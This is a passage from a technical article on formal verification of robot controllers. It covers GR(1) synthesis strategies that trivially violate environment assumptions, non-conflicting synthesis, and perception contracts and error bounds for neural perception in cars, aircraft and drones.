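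But the last part is still a plain implication between the recurring conditions, so the taxi may block the junction and never deliver its passenger. Slugs uses the strict version and still produced the parked robot. The strict version also rejects some specifications that a controller could meet under the plain implication, because meeting them requires the system to break a safety guarantee first and a recurring assumption later.

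### Strategies that leave the environment a way out

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness. After any finite sequence of moves that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its recurring assumptions. If L is the set of plays that the strategy allows and A the set that satisfies the recurring assumptions, then

prefixes(L) = prefixes(L ∩ A).

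The parked robot violates the new requirement because once the robot has parked, the obstacle can never again reach both of its goals. With this requirement, the algorithm returns the sensible strategy for the maze.

Adding another GR(1) guarantee cannot enforce non-conflictingness, because a guarantee is evaluated on one play at a time, and non-conflictingness depends on which other plays remain possible. The algorithm therefore needs four nested fixed-point computations instead of three. Its worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

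Cooperative synthesis, as defined by Ehlers and colleagues, has nearly the same requirement. From every state of the controller, some continuation must satisfy both the assumptions and the guarantees. Their algorithm can also directly replace the ordinary one, and it remains singly exponential. An earlier procedure for unrestricted temporal logic offers several levels of cooperation but takes doubly exponential time. Ehlers and colleagues made their method practical for robots by restricting it to GR(1) and one kind of cooperation.

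Both methods can fail where ordinary synthesis succeeds. For example, if the maze robot had to guard the lower middle cell permanently, the obstacle could never get from one of its goals to the other. Ordinary synthesis would still succeed, because the robot would make the assumption false by doing its job. No non-conflicting strategy would exist, and from this the engineer would learn that the robot's task and the assumption about the obstacle are incompatible.

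Both methods also ensure only that the environment can meet its assumptions. Suppose a robot blocks a corridor but steps aside for a moment every hour. Another robot could get through by arriving at the right moment, so the first robot's strategy is non-conflicting, though people might not consider it cooperative. If the second robot always arrives a minute late, it never gets through, the assumption fails, and the first robot no longer has to reach its goals.

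According to Majumdar and colleagues, obliging games are harder to win because the system must reach its goals even if the environment doesn't meet its assumptions. Assume-admissible synthesis expects the environment to play well, which is a stronger assumption than Majumdar and colleagues make, and it requires solving two synthesis problems. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when the specification would let them. They also offer faster ways to detect specifications that allow such interference.

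These methods all address violations caused by the controller. If the environment breaks an assumption on its own, the controller may still behave arbitrarily (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*).

### Robot supervisors that stop trying

Conner and colleagues studied how the wording of a specification affects this problem in robot supervisors, which decide what action a robot should take next, such as moving, grabbing or placing an item. Each action reports either completion or failure. The researchers generated GR(1) specifications from descriptions of the available actions, synthesised strategies with the slugs tool, and translated the acceptable ones into state machines that run on robots.

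The experiments used four domains: a coffee maker (basic and extended), a puzzle about ferrying animals across two rivers, a simulated robot that delivers bread and butter (with and without doors), and a quadcopter that flies through gates. Counting each version separately gives six comparisons. Each comparison varied how the specification encodes actions, how it handles repeated failures, and whether it remembers unfinished actions.

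Repeated failures need special treatment because an environment that makes every action fail can stop any robot from reaching its goal. One formulation, Fair-Outcome, adds an assumption that attempts eventually succeed. For movement it reads

GF(move → next completed),

meaning that at infinitely many steps, if the robot is moving, the move succeeds. This assumption is weaker than it looks. The delivery robot has to log every failure before it tries again, and during the logging step it isn't moving. The condition then holds because its trigger is false, so an environment that makes every move fail still satisfies the assumption. The specification was unrealizable in the river puzzle and in both delivery tasks.

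The natural repair is a memory variable called "pending". It becomes true when the robot starts to move and stays true until a move succeeds. The new assumption is

GF(pending → next completed).

Logging a failure no longer satisfied the assumption, and the specifications became realizable. But the supervisor decides whether the robot tries again. If the robot stops trying after a failure, no move can succeed, so "pending" stays true forever and the assumption is false. The supervisor then has no obligation to deliver anything.

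Slugs produced such strategies. In one, the delivery robot enters a cycle of three states in which it repeatedly tries to place an item and never tries to move again. No path leads from the cycle to the end of the task. The researchers synthesised the delivery task without doors 44 times with this formulation, using two encodings and 22 variable declaration orders, and all 44 strategies contained such a trap. Neither synthesis time nor memory use clearly indicated the problem.

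They also tried adding a guarantee that a robot with a pending move keeps retrying, but the strategy stayed the same, including its trap. The new guarantee was a recurring one, and because the assumption was broken, the supervisor did not have to meet it either.

The alternative formulation, System-Goal, weakens the guarantee instead of making an assumption about success. It requires that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an action fails. Without the memory variable, this was the only formulation that yielded executable controllers with both encodings in all six comparisons. With the memory variable, one delivery specification did not finish within the ten-hour limit.

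Despite its name, System-Goal guarantees only that the robot reaches its goal if failures eventually stop. If they continue forever, even with successes in between, the supervisor may satisfy its guarantee without ever finishing the task. For the quadcopter, the goal is "finished or failed", so a controlled abort counts as reaching it. The weakness is at least visible in the guarantee, where a reviewer can judge it, and the supervisor cannot remove its obligation by refusing to try.

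The results also show how well the well-separation check predicts traps. The table counts the generated specifications for which the study reports a result.

| Comparison | Specifications | Not well-separated | Of these: executable controller | Of these: trap | Of these: unrealizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, basic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee maker, extended | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
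| Two rivers | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Delivery without doors | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Delivery with doors | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadcopter | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 21 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

All five specifications that led to a trap failed the check, and all 24 that passed it yielded executable controllers. But 11 of the 21 that failed also yielded executable controllers, so rejecting every specification that failed would discard many usable ones. The 45 specifications are variants of a few tasks from one laboratory, so 21 of 45 is a poor estimate of how often specifications fail in general. Conner and colleagues leave open whether well-separation is necessary to exclude such traps.

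They therefore also audit each synthesised strategy. The audit searches all the states the strategy can reach for cycles from which no path leads to the goal. It detected the traps in the delivery and quadcopter strategies, so the pipeline did not build controllers from those strategies. A strategy passes if the goal always remains reachable, even if the robot can circle forever without reaching it. The audit also doesn't test whether the environment can still satisfy its assumptions, so it cannot replace a non-conflicting synthesis algorithm.

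## How accurate must perception be for a control proof to go through?

The robot supervisors in the last section receive each move's success or failure as a plain fact. The braking car's controller has only a neural network's estimate of the distance, so a proof about the car has to assume a limit on the estimate's error. The network doesn't come with such a limit, so whoever writes the proof has to choose one. A poor choice makes the proof either fail or not apply to the real car.

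### Why a perception network has no specification of its own

An engineer can specify what a sorting routine must return for any list, but can't specify which images show an obstacle 35 m away. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu pointed out in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) that a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, and that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for the networks that read such images.

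One proposal is to specify the network on small groups of images. A clustering algorithm collects training images that lie close together and share a label, such as "red light". A solver then tries to prove that the network gives this label to every image within a certain radius of the group's centre. A proof about the car can use this result only while the camera's images stay inside these regions. The solver's part was demonstrated on collision-avoidance networks for drones, which have five inputs instead of 1.8 million.

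Requirements on the whole system are easier to state than requirements on pixels. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, observe that a lane is difficult to define by pixel brightness, while the safety requirement of a lane-keeping system is fairly obvious. The methods below therefore express the requirement on perception in the quantities the controller uses, such as distance or position.

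### Assuming that the controller knows the true state

The simplest assumption is that perception is perfect, so p always equals d and b is 0. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues sensibly start with this assumption because any error they find must then come from the controller or the model of the vehicle.

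Assuming that the controller receives the true state is a poor place for a proof to stop, because the proof then covers fog and clear weather equally, even if perception works only in clear weather. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* simulated 54 cruise-control scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe when the controller received the true state from the simulator. When it relied on real networks to detect cars and lanes, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure, and the nine safe scenarios were the ones in clear weather. The other five kinds of weather were deliberately extreme, so 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often such systems fail on the road.

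### The largest error the braking car tolerates

Most proofs could tolerate some error. For the braking car, b has to stay below 6.7 m, the difference between the trigger distance of 40 m and the stopping distance of 33.3 m. For any speed v, deceleration a and trigger distance s, the condition is

b < s − v²/(2a).

The table gives the limit on b for several speeds and trigger distances, with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and no delay.

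| Speed | Stopping distance | Limit on b, trigger at 35 m | Limit on b, trigger at 40 m | Limit on b, trigger at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 26.7 m | 31.7 m | 41.7 m |
| 18 m/s | 27.0 m | 8.0 m | 13.0 m | 23.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 1.7 m | 6.7 m | 16.7 m |
| 22 m/s | 40.3 m | car collides even if b = 0 | car collides even if b = 0 | 9.7 m |

The limit falls quickly as the car goes faster, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Going from 20 to 21 m/s roughly halves the limit, to 3.25 m. So if the planner's supplier relaxes its guarantee by 1 m/s, the perception supplier has to roughly halve the network's worst error, although neither contract mentions the other component. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 6 needs the full 40 m to stop, which leaves no room for error. A delay of 0.1 s between image and braking adds 2 m to the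 stopping distance.

A longer trigger distance allows for larger perception errors but can make the car stop too early. With a trigger at 50 m, if perception underestimates the distance by 16.7 m, the car starts braking 66.7 m from the obstacle and stops 33.3 m short of it.

The slack of a proof is the gap between the error bound it assumes and the largest bound for which it would still succeed. A proof for the original car that assumes b = 5 has a slack of 1.7 m. If the network errs by up to 6 m, the assumption is false, but the engineer can replace 5 with 6 and the proof still succeeds. The 9 m error on the rainy evening exceeds the 6.7 m limit, so no proof can accommodate it unless the engineer changes the car.

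Slack matters most for proofs that assume perfect perception, because such a proof doesn't show how much slack there is. For example, with a trigger at 33.4 m, the braking car is provably safe for b = 0, but an error of 7 cm is enough to cause a collision.

### The weakest requirement that still gives safety

A fixed bound is stricter than necessary for safety. If the network underestimates the distance to the obstacle, the car only brakes early. An estimate of 120 m when the true distance is 90 m has no effect, because the car doesn't need to brake at either distance. Since this controller keeps braking once it has started, the necessary and sufficient condition for safety is that p falls to 40 m or less at some moment while the car is still more than 33.3 m away.

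Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such requirements automatically for systems with finitely many states. They separate the controller and vehicle from the camera and network. Their algorithm lets the network report anything and marks every sequence of true and reported states that ends in an accident. It then works backwards, blocking any report that leads to a state from which an accident follows whatever the network reports next. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, meaning that a network keeps this system safe exactly when all its sequences are among them.

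They applied the method to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. In the coarsest model, each quantity has three possible values, so the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is far to the right and heading further right, only the three outputs that make the controller turn left are acceptable. When it is far to the right but heading straight, six are acceptable, because only an order to turn right would take it off the taxiway. Many wrong outputs are therefore harmless, and the researchers' industry partner uses these rules to help work out requirements for the network. The method also handled a version with 303 possible outputs in 82 seconds. In that version, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, while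 the assumption, which refers only to the network's outputs, had 301.

A useless network can satisfy the weakest assumption. A network that always reports a distance of 0 keeps the braking car safe, since the car stops at once, 66.7 m from the obstacle. In the coarse TaxiNet model, the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that it stays safe if the network always reports this starting state. A network whose output doesn't depend on the camera image would therefore satisfy the assumption, but only because the model contains no wind or uneven ground to push the aircraft off the line. The rules for individual states exclude this network because it gives an unacceptable answer for images taken far from the line.

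The computed assumption can also be empty. If the braking car starts 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, no sequence of reports prevents the collision, so improving the network would not help. The assumption can be empty for another reason if the engineer asks for one about the reports alone, which a monitor on the vehicle could check without knowing the true state. Such an assumption is stricter because it must rule out every report that would be dangerous in some true state consistent with the earlier reports.

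### The two conditions of a perception contract

The weakest requirement depends only on the controller and the vehicle, so it may differ greatly from how a particular network behaves. A perception contract connects the requirement to the network's behavior. It is a map M from each true state x to the set M(x) of values that perception may output there, and the proof uses M in place of the network.

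The definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a set R of safe states that the system should never leave. It writes h(x, e) for the network's report in state x under environmental conditions e, such as fog or darkness. The controller g turns a report into a command, and f gives the next state. M has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: for every x in R and every e in the range considered, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
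2. Correctness: for every x in R and every report y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

If the car starts in R and both conditions hold, it stays in R. In the earlier sections' terms, the range of conditions e is perception's assumption and M is its guarantee. An earlier version, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), states correctness for whole runs instead of single steps.

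For the braking car, M(d) is the interval from d − b to d + b. Suppose the network's worst error is 5 m.

| b in the contract | Conformance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | fails: the network can be off by 5 m | holds |
| 6 m | holds | holds |
| 20 m | holds | fails: braking may start 20 m from the obstacle |

Widening the contract makes it easier for the network to meet but harder to use in proving the car safe. If the worst error is 9 m at every distance, no value of b satisfies both conditions. Hsieh and colleagues describe two extreme contracts that hold for any network. One allows every possible report, so it proves nothing. The other allows exactly the reports that the network gives, which makes the proof as hard as analysing the network itself.

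Checking only correctness can also produce a vacuous pass. If M(x) is empty for some state x, no report can violate correctness there. Conformance rules this out because the real network always reports something.

The same tension appears when the map runs in the other direction. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a network that takes a reported value and returns a set that should contain the true one. A set containing every possible value would never be wrong, but it would be useless for designing a controller. The training loss therefore penalizes both missing the true value and the size of the set, with an adjustable weight to balance the two.

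A controller can use such a set directly by acting on the most dangerous state in it. The braking car could brake as soon as the smallest possible distance, p − b, falls to 33.4 m. Safety then no longer limits b to 6.7 m, because the car brakes farther from the obstacle as b grows. Usefulness limits b instead, since with b = 60 m the car would brake for obstacles that may be more than 150 m away. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* takes this approach and adds a softer requirement that the correction interfere as little as possible, to rule out a car that always brakes.

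### Starting from safety or from data

Hsieh and colleagues build a contract that is correct by construction. They divide the states into regions, and in each region they use data to fit the network's typical estimate as a linear function of the true value. This captures systematic errors, such as a tendency to place the car too far to the left. An optimisation program then searches the estimates that would take the car out of R for the one closest to the typical estimate, and the contract allows every estimate closer than that. They wait until the contract is built to measure how many of the network's actual estimates it allows.

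The resulting radius depends on how the engineer proves safety. In the lane-keeping example, the proof requires that the car's tracking error never grows, which is stricter than staying in the lane. When the car is exactly on the centre line, this requirement allows no perception error, even though the car is 2 m from leaving the lane. If perception reports that the car is slightly to the left, the car steers right and its tracking error grows. Hsieh and colleagues found that the contract matched the network poorly in parts of the state space and attributed this to the strong requirement.

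A radius of zero also creates the vacuous case described above. The method subtracts the solver's margin of error from the distance it finds, so where the true minimum is 0, the formula as written gives a negative radius. The contract then allows no report, so it passes the correctness check vacuously.

*Refining Perception Contracts* starts from conformance instead. Li, Yang and colleagues fit both the centre and the radius to data, so the bound can be wider in states where the network is less accurate. This can allow a proof to succeed where a fixed bound would make it fail. Suppose the braking car's network errs by up to 10% of the distance. At 100 m that is 10 m, so a fixed bound for the whole approach would have to be at least 10 m, and the proof would fail. With the varying bound, the car starts braking at the latest when 1.1 times d is 40, at a true distance of 36.4 m, and stops in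 time. The proof would hold for any relative error below 20%.

Data can't show that a network conforms in every case, so the method aims for a chosen percentage. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the true percentage is at most ε below the measured one, it needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For an automatic landing system, the researchers wanted 90% conformance with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, which takes about 34,500 samples, of which at least 91% must lie inside the contract. Strictly, this formula applies to a contract chosen before anyone looks at the samples, and the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A fresh set would close that gap. The result also holds only for states and conditions drawn in the same way as the samples.

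A contract fitted to data may be too wide for the correctness proof to succeed. The algorithm then splits the set of starting states, removes lighting conditions in which the network does badly, fits a new contract, and tries the proof again. For one set of approaches to the runway, it succeeded after 12 rounds. It had removed much of the dim lighting and some conditions of nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings. For another set, it reported starting positions and lighting conditions from which the aircraft would miss the required path.

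Each round improves the network's measured accuracy by strengthening the assumption about the environment, so someone has to confirm before each landing that the light and the sun's angle are within the permitted range.

Two further papers fit bounds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on data held back from training to set a bound that a chosen share of new errors from the same source should stay below. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the bound depend on the state. On a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, this gave much smaller sets of reachable states than time-dependent bounds did. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds a genetic algorithm that divides the states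 into regions chosen to make the bounds as tight as possible.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the set of permitted values with a probability distribution over the network's outputs for each true state, so the analysis yields a probability of safety instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### Bounding the error between training examples

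An accuracy percentage doesn't limit how large the remaining errors can be. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) bounds the error in states without data by assuming that the error can't change too quickly from one state to the next. The Lipschitz constant L of the error is the largest rate at which it can change. If the network errs by 2 m at a distance of 36 m and L is 0.5, then at 37 m it errs by at most 2.5 m.

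They offer three bounds:

1. A single bound for the whole region covered by the data. It is simple, but one spike in the error makes it loose everywhere.
2. The error at a training example plus L times the distance to it, using whichever example gives the lowest total. This bound grows with the uncertainty about where the vehicle is.
3. The worst training error near the planned path plus L times the dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the region that contains no training example. This bound is loose if the data have large gaps.

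Suppose an engineer has tested the braking car's network every 2 m, so the dispersion is 1 m, and found errors of up to 5 m. If L is 0.5, the third bound gives 5.5 m and the proof succeeds with 1.2 m of slack. If L is 2, the bound is 7 m and the proof fails on the same test data. The result therefore depends on L, which the tests don't directly show.

L must be finite. Chou and colleagues therefore assume training data without noise, because two different errors recorded in the same state would mean an infinite rate of change. A real network could still fail to have a finite L if its distance estimate jumps when it stops recognising the obstacle.

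The engineer also needs a value for L that is not too low. The steepest change between any two samples is only a lower bound on L, since a steeper change may lie between samples. Chou and colleagues use extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to values outside it. Their estimate exceeds L with a chosen probability, but that probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The proof also needs other estimated constants. If it uses three, each estimated from independent samples and correct with 95% probability, all three are correct with about 86% probability.

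The distance between two states must also account for everything that affects the error. Chou and colleagues include the obstacles' positions in the state and assume that the robot knows them. If the braking car's state contains only d, an image taken at 36 m in rain and one taken at 36 m in sunshine are zero metres apart. Tests on dry days would then appear to bound the error in the rain. Adding the amount of rain to the state fixes the definition, but the engineer then needs data from rainy days to keep the dispersion small.

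Finally, the bound applies only within the region that the data cover, so the planner by Chou and colleagues rejects any path that could leave it. In 150 simulated drives, the car always stayed within the predicted distance of its planned path. Without this and the related validity checks, it strayed further than predicted in 90 of 150 drives. The researchers also tested a planner that assumed perfect knowledge of the state. Its predictions failed in 60 of 150 drives and in 142 of 150 flights with a simulated quadcopter. All training and test images came from a simulator, and the researchers say that a network trained this way would still need to be adapted to real images.

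## Do real perception networks meet the bounds that proofs assume?

The braking proof assumes that the network is never off by more than b metres. Tests on a finite set of images can't confirm this, but they can show how often the network stayed within a bound or how large its average error was. In the studies that give an exact share, between 0.2% and 28% of reports fell outside the bound that the safety argument used. Many of the vehicles stayed safe anyway, often for reasons that the proofs don't cover.

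### Contracts that cover 92% and 72% of reports

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues studied an automatic landing system and a racing drone, running the actual perception code for both on simulated images. The aircraft descends along a 3° slope from about 2.3 km away, and to meet the safety requirement it must stay within a series of boxes that shrink toward the touchdown point. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The drone has to fly through a sequence of gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once and favours those that match the camera image.

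In each round, the refinement algorithm described earlier computes every position the aircraft could reach given any perception values the contract allows. It accepts the contract if all these positions lie in the boxes, returns a counterexample if at some moment they all lie outside, and otherwise starts another round. The drone needed 23 rounds, after which only conditions close to clear air and bright light remained.

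The sample sizes below come from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula given earlier. For the drone it gives ln(100)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 5,756 samples.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that the safety theorem needs inside the contract | 100% | 100% |
| Share that the researchers aimed for | 90% | 70% |
| Samples needed | about 34,500 (1% gap, 99.9% confidence) | about 5,756 (2% gap, 99% confidence) |
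| Share measured when fitting the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share measured along simulated flights in approved conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights in approved conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Flights in rejected conditions that violated the requirement | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The figures of 92.4% and 72.4% reflect targets that the researchers chose in advance, so they don't measure how good the two perception systems are. The algorithm makes each contract just wide enough to cover the target share of reports. The researchers set a lower target for the drone because its perception is "highly sensitive". A wider contract would have covered more reports, but the proof could then have failed.

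### Why the landings were safe anyway

The theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays inside the computed set of positions if every report lies inside the contract. Of the roughly 30,000 reports from the 30 simulated landings, 29,590 were inside the contract and about 410 were outside, or roughly 14 per landing. If each report had an independent 1.4% chance of falling outside, all the reports in a 1,000-report landing would be inside about once in a million landings. Yet the aircraft stayed inside the computed set in 29 of the 30 landings.

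One likely reason is that the errors are not independent. Consecutive images look almost the same, so a bad view tends to produce a series of bad reports. In the extreme case, all 410 could come from the one landing that left the computed set, and the other 29 would have satisfied the contract throughout. Li and colleagues give only the total, so the distribution could be anywhere between that extreme and an even spread.

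The computed set also leaves a margin, because it has to contain flights in which perception makes the worst permitted error at every step. Real errors partly cancel, and after a single bad report the controller can correct its course when it gets the next good one. The boxes are larger than the computed set, and the landing that left the set still met the safety requirement.

All of this makes the good results plausible, but none of it is part of the theorem. Since some reports fell outside the contract, the theorem's premise is false for the actual perception code. The proof shows that an aircraft whose perception satisfied the contract would land safely. The evidence about the aircraft with its actual perception is the 30 simulations, which is a small sample. Even if 9.5% of landings failed, 30 in a row would be safe about one time in twenty. For the drone's 20 flights, the corresponding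 failure rate is 14%.

The analysis is more convincing as a way of finding dangerous conditions. Most of the flights in rejected conditions violated the requirement. When the researchers widened the starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, along with the range of starting distances, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from that region failed. It is less clear how much the proof contributed, because the algorithm narrows the lighting conditions based on perception error, and a map of where the network errs most might have ruled out many of the same conditions.

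### TaxiNet's average error and its worst positions

Boeing developed TaxiNet, the taxiing network from the last section, as an experiment. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the system always track the centre line to within 1.5 m. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports average errors of 1.185 m in position and 7.86° in heading on 11,108 images from Boeing. If the network were always off by 1.185 m in the same direction, a perfect controller would hold the aircraft 1.185 m from the line, leaving only 0.3 m for all other sources of error. Errors in alternating directions partly cancel, but some errors are larger than the average. The two papers may have tested different versions of the network.

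The 2023 analysis used the looser limits mentioned earlier, 8 m and 35°, and sorted positions into five bands and headings into three. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* lists the bands, which are 3.2 m wide for position and about 23° wide for heading. Even with bands this wide, TaxiNet chose the right one for only 62.4% of positions and 70.0% of headings. The errors were also unevenly spread.

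| True position | Images | Reported in the right band | Reported in the centre band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Left | 2,693 | 36.8% | 62.7% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Right | 3,304 | 65.8% | 33.9% |
| Far right | 629 | 35.6% | 24.0% |

The network performs best on the centre line, where a mistake is least dangerous. The researchers think this is because its training images mostly showed an aircraft following the line. The network almost never confused left with right when estimating position, but it did so more often when estimating heading. When the aircraft pointed right, it reported left in 10.7% of images.

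Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates from the same number of images to test the weakest assumption they had computed for TaxiNet. With perfect perception, their model of the aircraft is safe. With the measured error rates, the probability that the network breaks the assumption approaches 1 as taxiing time increases, for both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network. They tested the stricter form of the assumption, which refers only to the network's outputs, so the network can break it without the aircraft leaving the taxiway.

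The limit of 1 also matters less than how fast the probability approaches it, because anything that keeps having at least some fixed chance of happening will happen eventually. The probabilities published with the closed-loop analysis allow a rough calculation. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, so the controller should tell it to go straight. With TaxiNet's errors, the controller does so 61% of the time, orders a right turn 27% of the time and orders a left turn 12% of the time. After a right turn, the aircraft is in the next band and points right. A second right turn would take it past 35°, and the controller orders one with a probability of 3.7%. The chance of this failure in the first two steps is therefore about 1%.

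That is far too high for an aircraft, but the model is crude. A single wrong command moves the modelled aircraft by a whole 3.2 m band, whereas a real aircraft would take more pictures before moving that far. The model also draws the perception error independently at each step, as if consecutive images were unrelated.

### A guard that takes another picture

The 2023 analysis also tested a safeguard. The researchers extracted rules from the network's internal values that predict when the network will be off by more than 1 m or 5°. If an image triggers a rule, the system rejects it and takes another. After too many rejections in a row, the system stops the aircraft or switches to a safe mode. The safeguard rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70.0% to 76.0% for heading, and the model's error probabilities fell.

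Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the system would very rarely have to stop. The published model allows ten attempts, and the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, but if the sun is shining into the camera, ten pictures from almost the same spot will probably all fail. The assumption therefore makes the safeguard look better here, although it made the system in the landing study look much worse than it was.

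The researchers acknowledge that their analysis needs independent, representative images from conditions that don't change. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the calculation became too slow beyond four steps.

Two other studies of the taxiing system looked for failures directly. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 m from the centre line. After 100 m of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 m of the line was below 90%. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the real network with ideal vision. The network added failures mainly near the edges of the runway, and in one case it mistook another runway marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. The effect of this marking would have been hard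 to predict, since the 2020 study had tried adding a tyre mark to the runway and dropped it because it had almost no effect on TaxiNet.

These results are from 2020 to 2024 and concern an experimental network, so they don't show how accurate such networks are in 2026.

### From perfect detection to a table of errors

A confusion matrix describes the accuracy of a detector that recognises kinds of objects, because mistaking one kind for another is not an error that can be measured in metres. The matrix is a table of how often the detector reports each kind of object for each true kind. A controller that is correct when the detector is always right can then be tested with the detector's real error rates.

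Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, combines a detector's confusion matrix with the controller to build a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Murray uses the chain to calculate the probability that the whole system meets its specification. In the paper's example, a car drives past a pedestrian on a sidewalk, and this probability depends on the car's parameters as well as on the detector's precision and recall.

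*Pacti* (2023), a tool for calculating with contracts, can work in the opposite direction. It starts from the probability of safety that the whole system needs and derives the true positive rate that the detector must reach, which is the share of objects of each kind that it recognises correctly. For each controller, the engineer first finds a straight line that gives a lower limit on the probability of safety for each true positive rate. Suppose the line is

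P ≥ 0.5 × TP + 0.49,

where TP is the true positive rate for pedestrians. If the system has to be safe with a probability of 0.97, then TP must be at least 0.96. A detector that recognises 93% of pedestrians in tests would not meet the assumption, and the engineer would know this before building the car.

This allows a direct comparison of the assumed and measured values. But a confusion matrix counts images one at a time, so it can't show whether errors come singly or in groups. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images, and a car takes five images before the last moment at which it can brake. If the errors are independent, the detector misses the pedestrian in all five images about once in 100,000 encounters. The confusion matrix would be the same if the detector always missed the same tenth of pedestrians, perhaps because of dark clothing, and always detected the rest. It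 would then miss the pedestrian in all five images in one encounter out of ten.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that researchers commonly ignore perception error and treat the estimated state as the true one. In the robot teams it studies, the error can be large and depends strongly on the formation, and ignoring it can cause the robots to lose sight of one another.

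### Lane keeping and cruise control

Hsieh and colleagues tested their lane-keeping contract on simulated roads with LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. In some conditions the contract contained over 90% of the estimates, but only when they divided the states more finely, narrowed the range of environments or changed the safety requirement. An estimate outside the contract doesn't imply that the car would have left its lane, because the proof required more than staying in the lane.

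*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* has the most detailed results on what happens when a car breaks its contract. With real networks, 45 of its 54 cruise-control scenarios were unsafe. The researchers then added the correction described earlier, in which the controller acts on the riskiest of a set of possible states. They proved that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

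In tests, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the time to finish them by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the remaining 12 failures to moments in the logs when the true state was outside the set.

The explanation is consistent with the theorem but probably incomplete. If the set misses the true state 8.8% of the time overall, some of the 33 successful runs probably contained misses too. The results also differ greatly between the three steering controllers.

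| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers drove on the same roads in the same weather, with the same networks and correction, so whether a miss leads to an accident seems to depend heavily on the controller. An engineer could not have predicted from the 91.2% alone which of the three cars would be safe.

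These tests used a small version of YOLOv8, an object detector from 2023. The 45 failures show that a correct controller can fail badly with a common detector, but they do not show how well the best detectors of 2026 would perform.

### A bound that held on a real quadcopter

Sun and colleagues tested a contract on a real quadcopter, which had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. The perception program is ordinary computer vision software that reads a printed marker on the pad. The only neural network in the system is the inverse contract described earlier, which returns a region that should contain the pad's true position.

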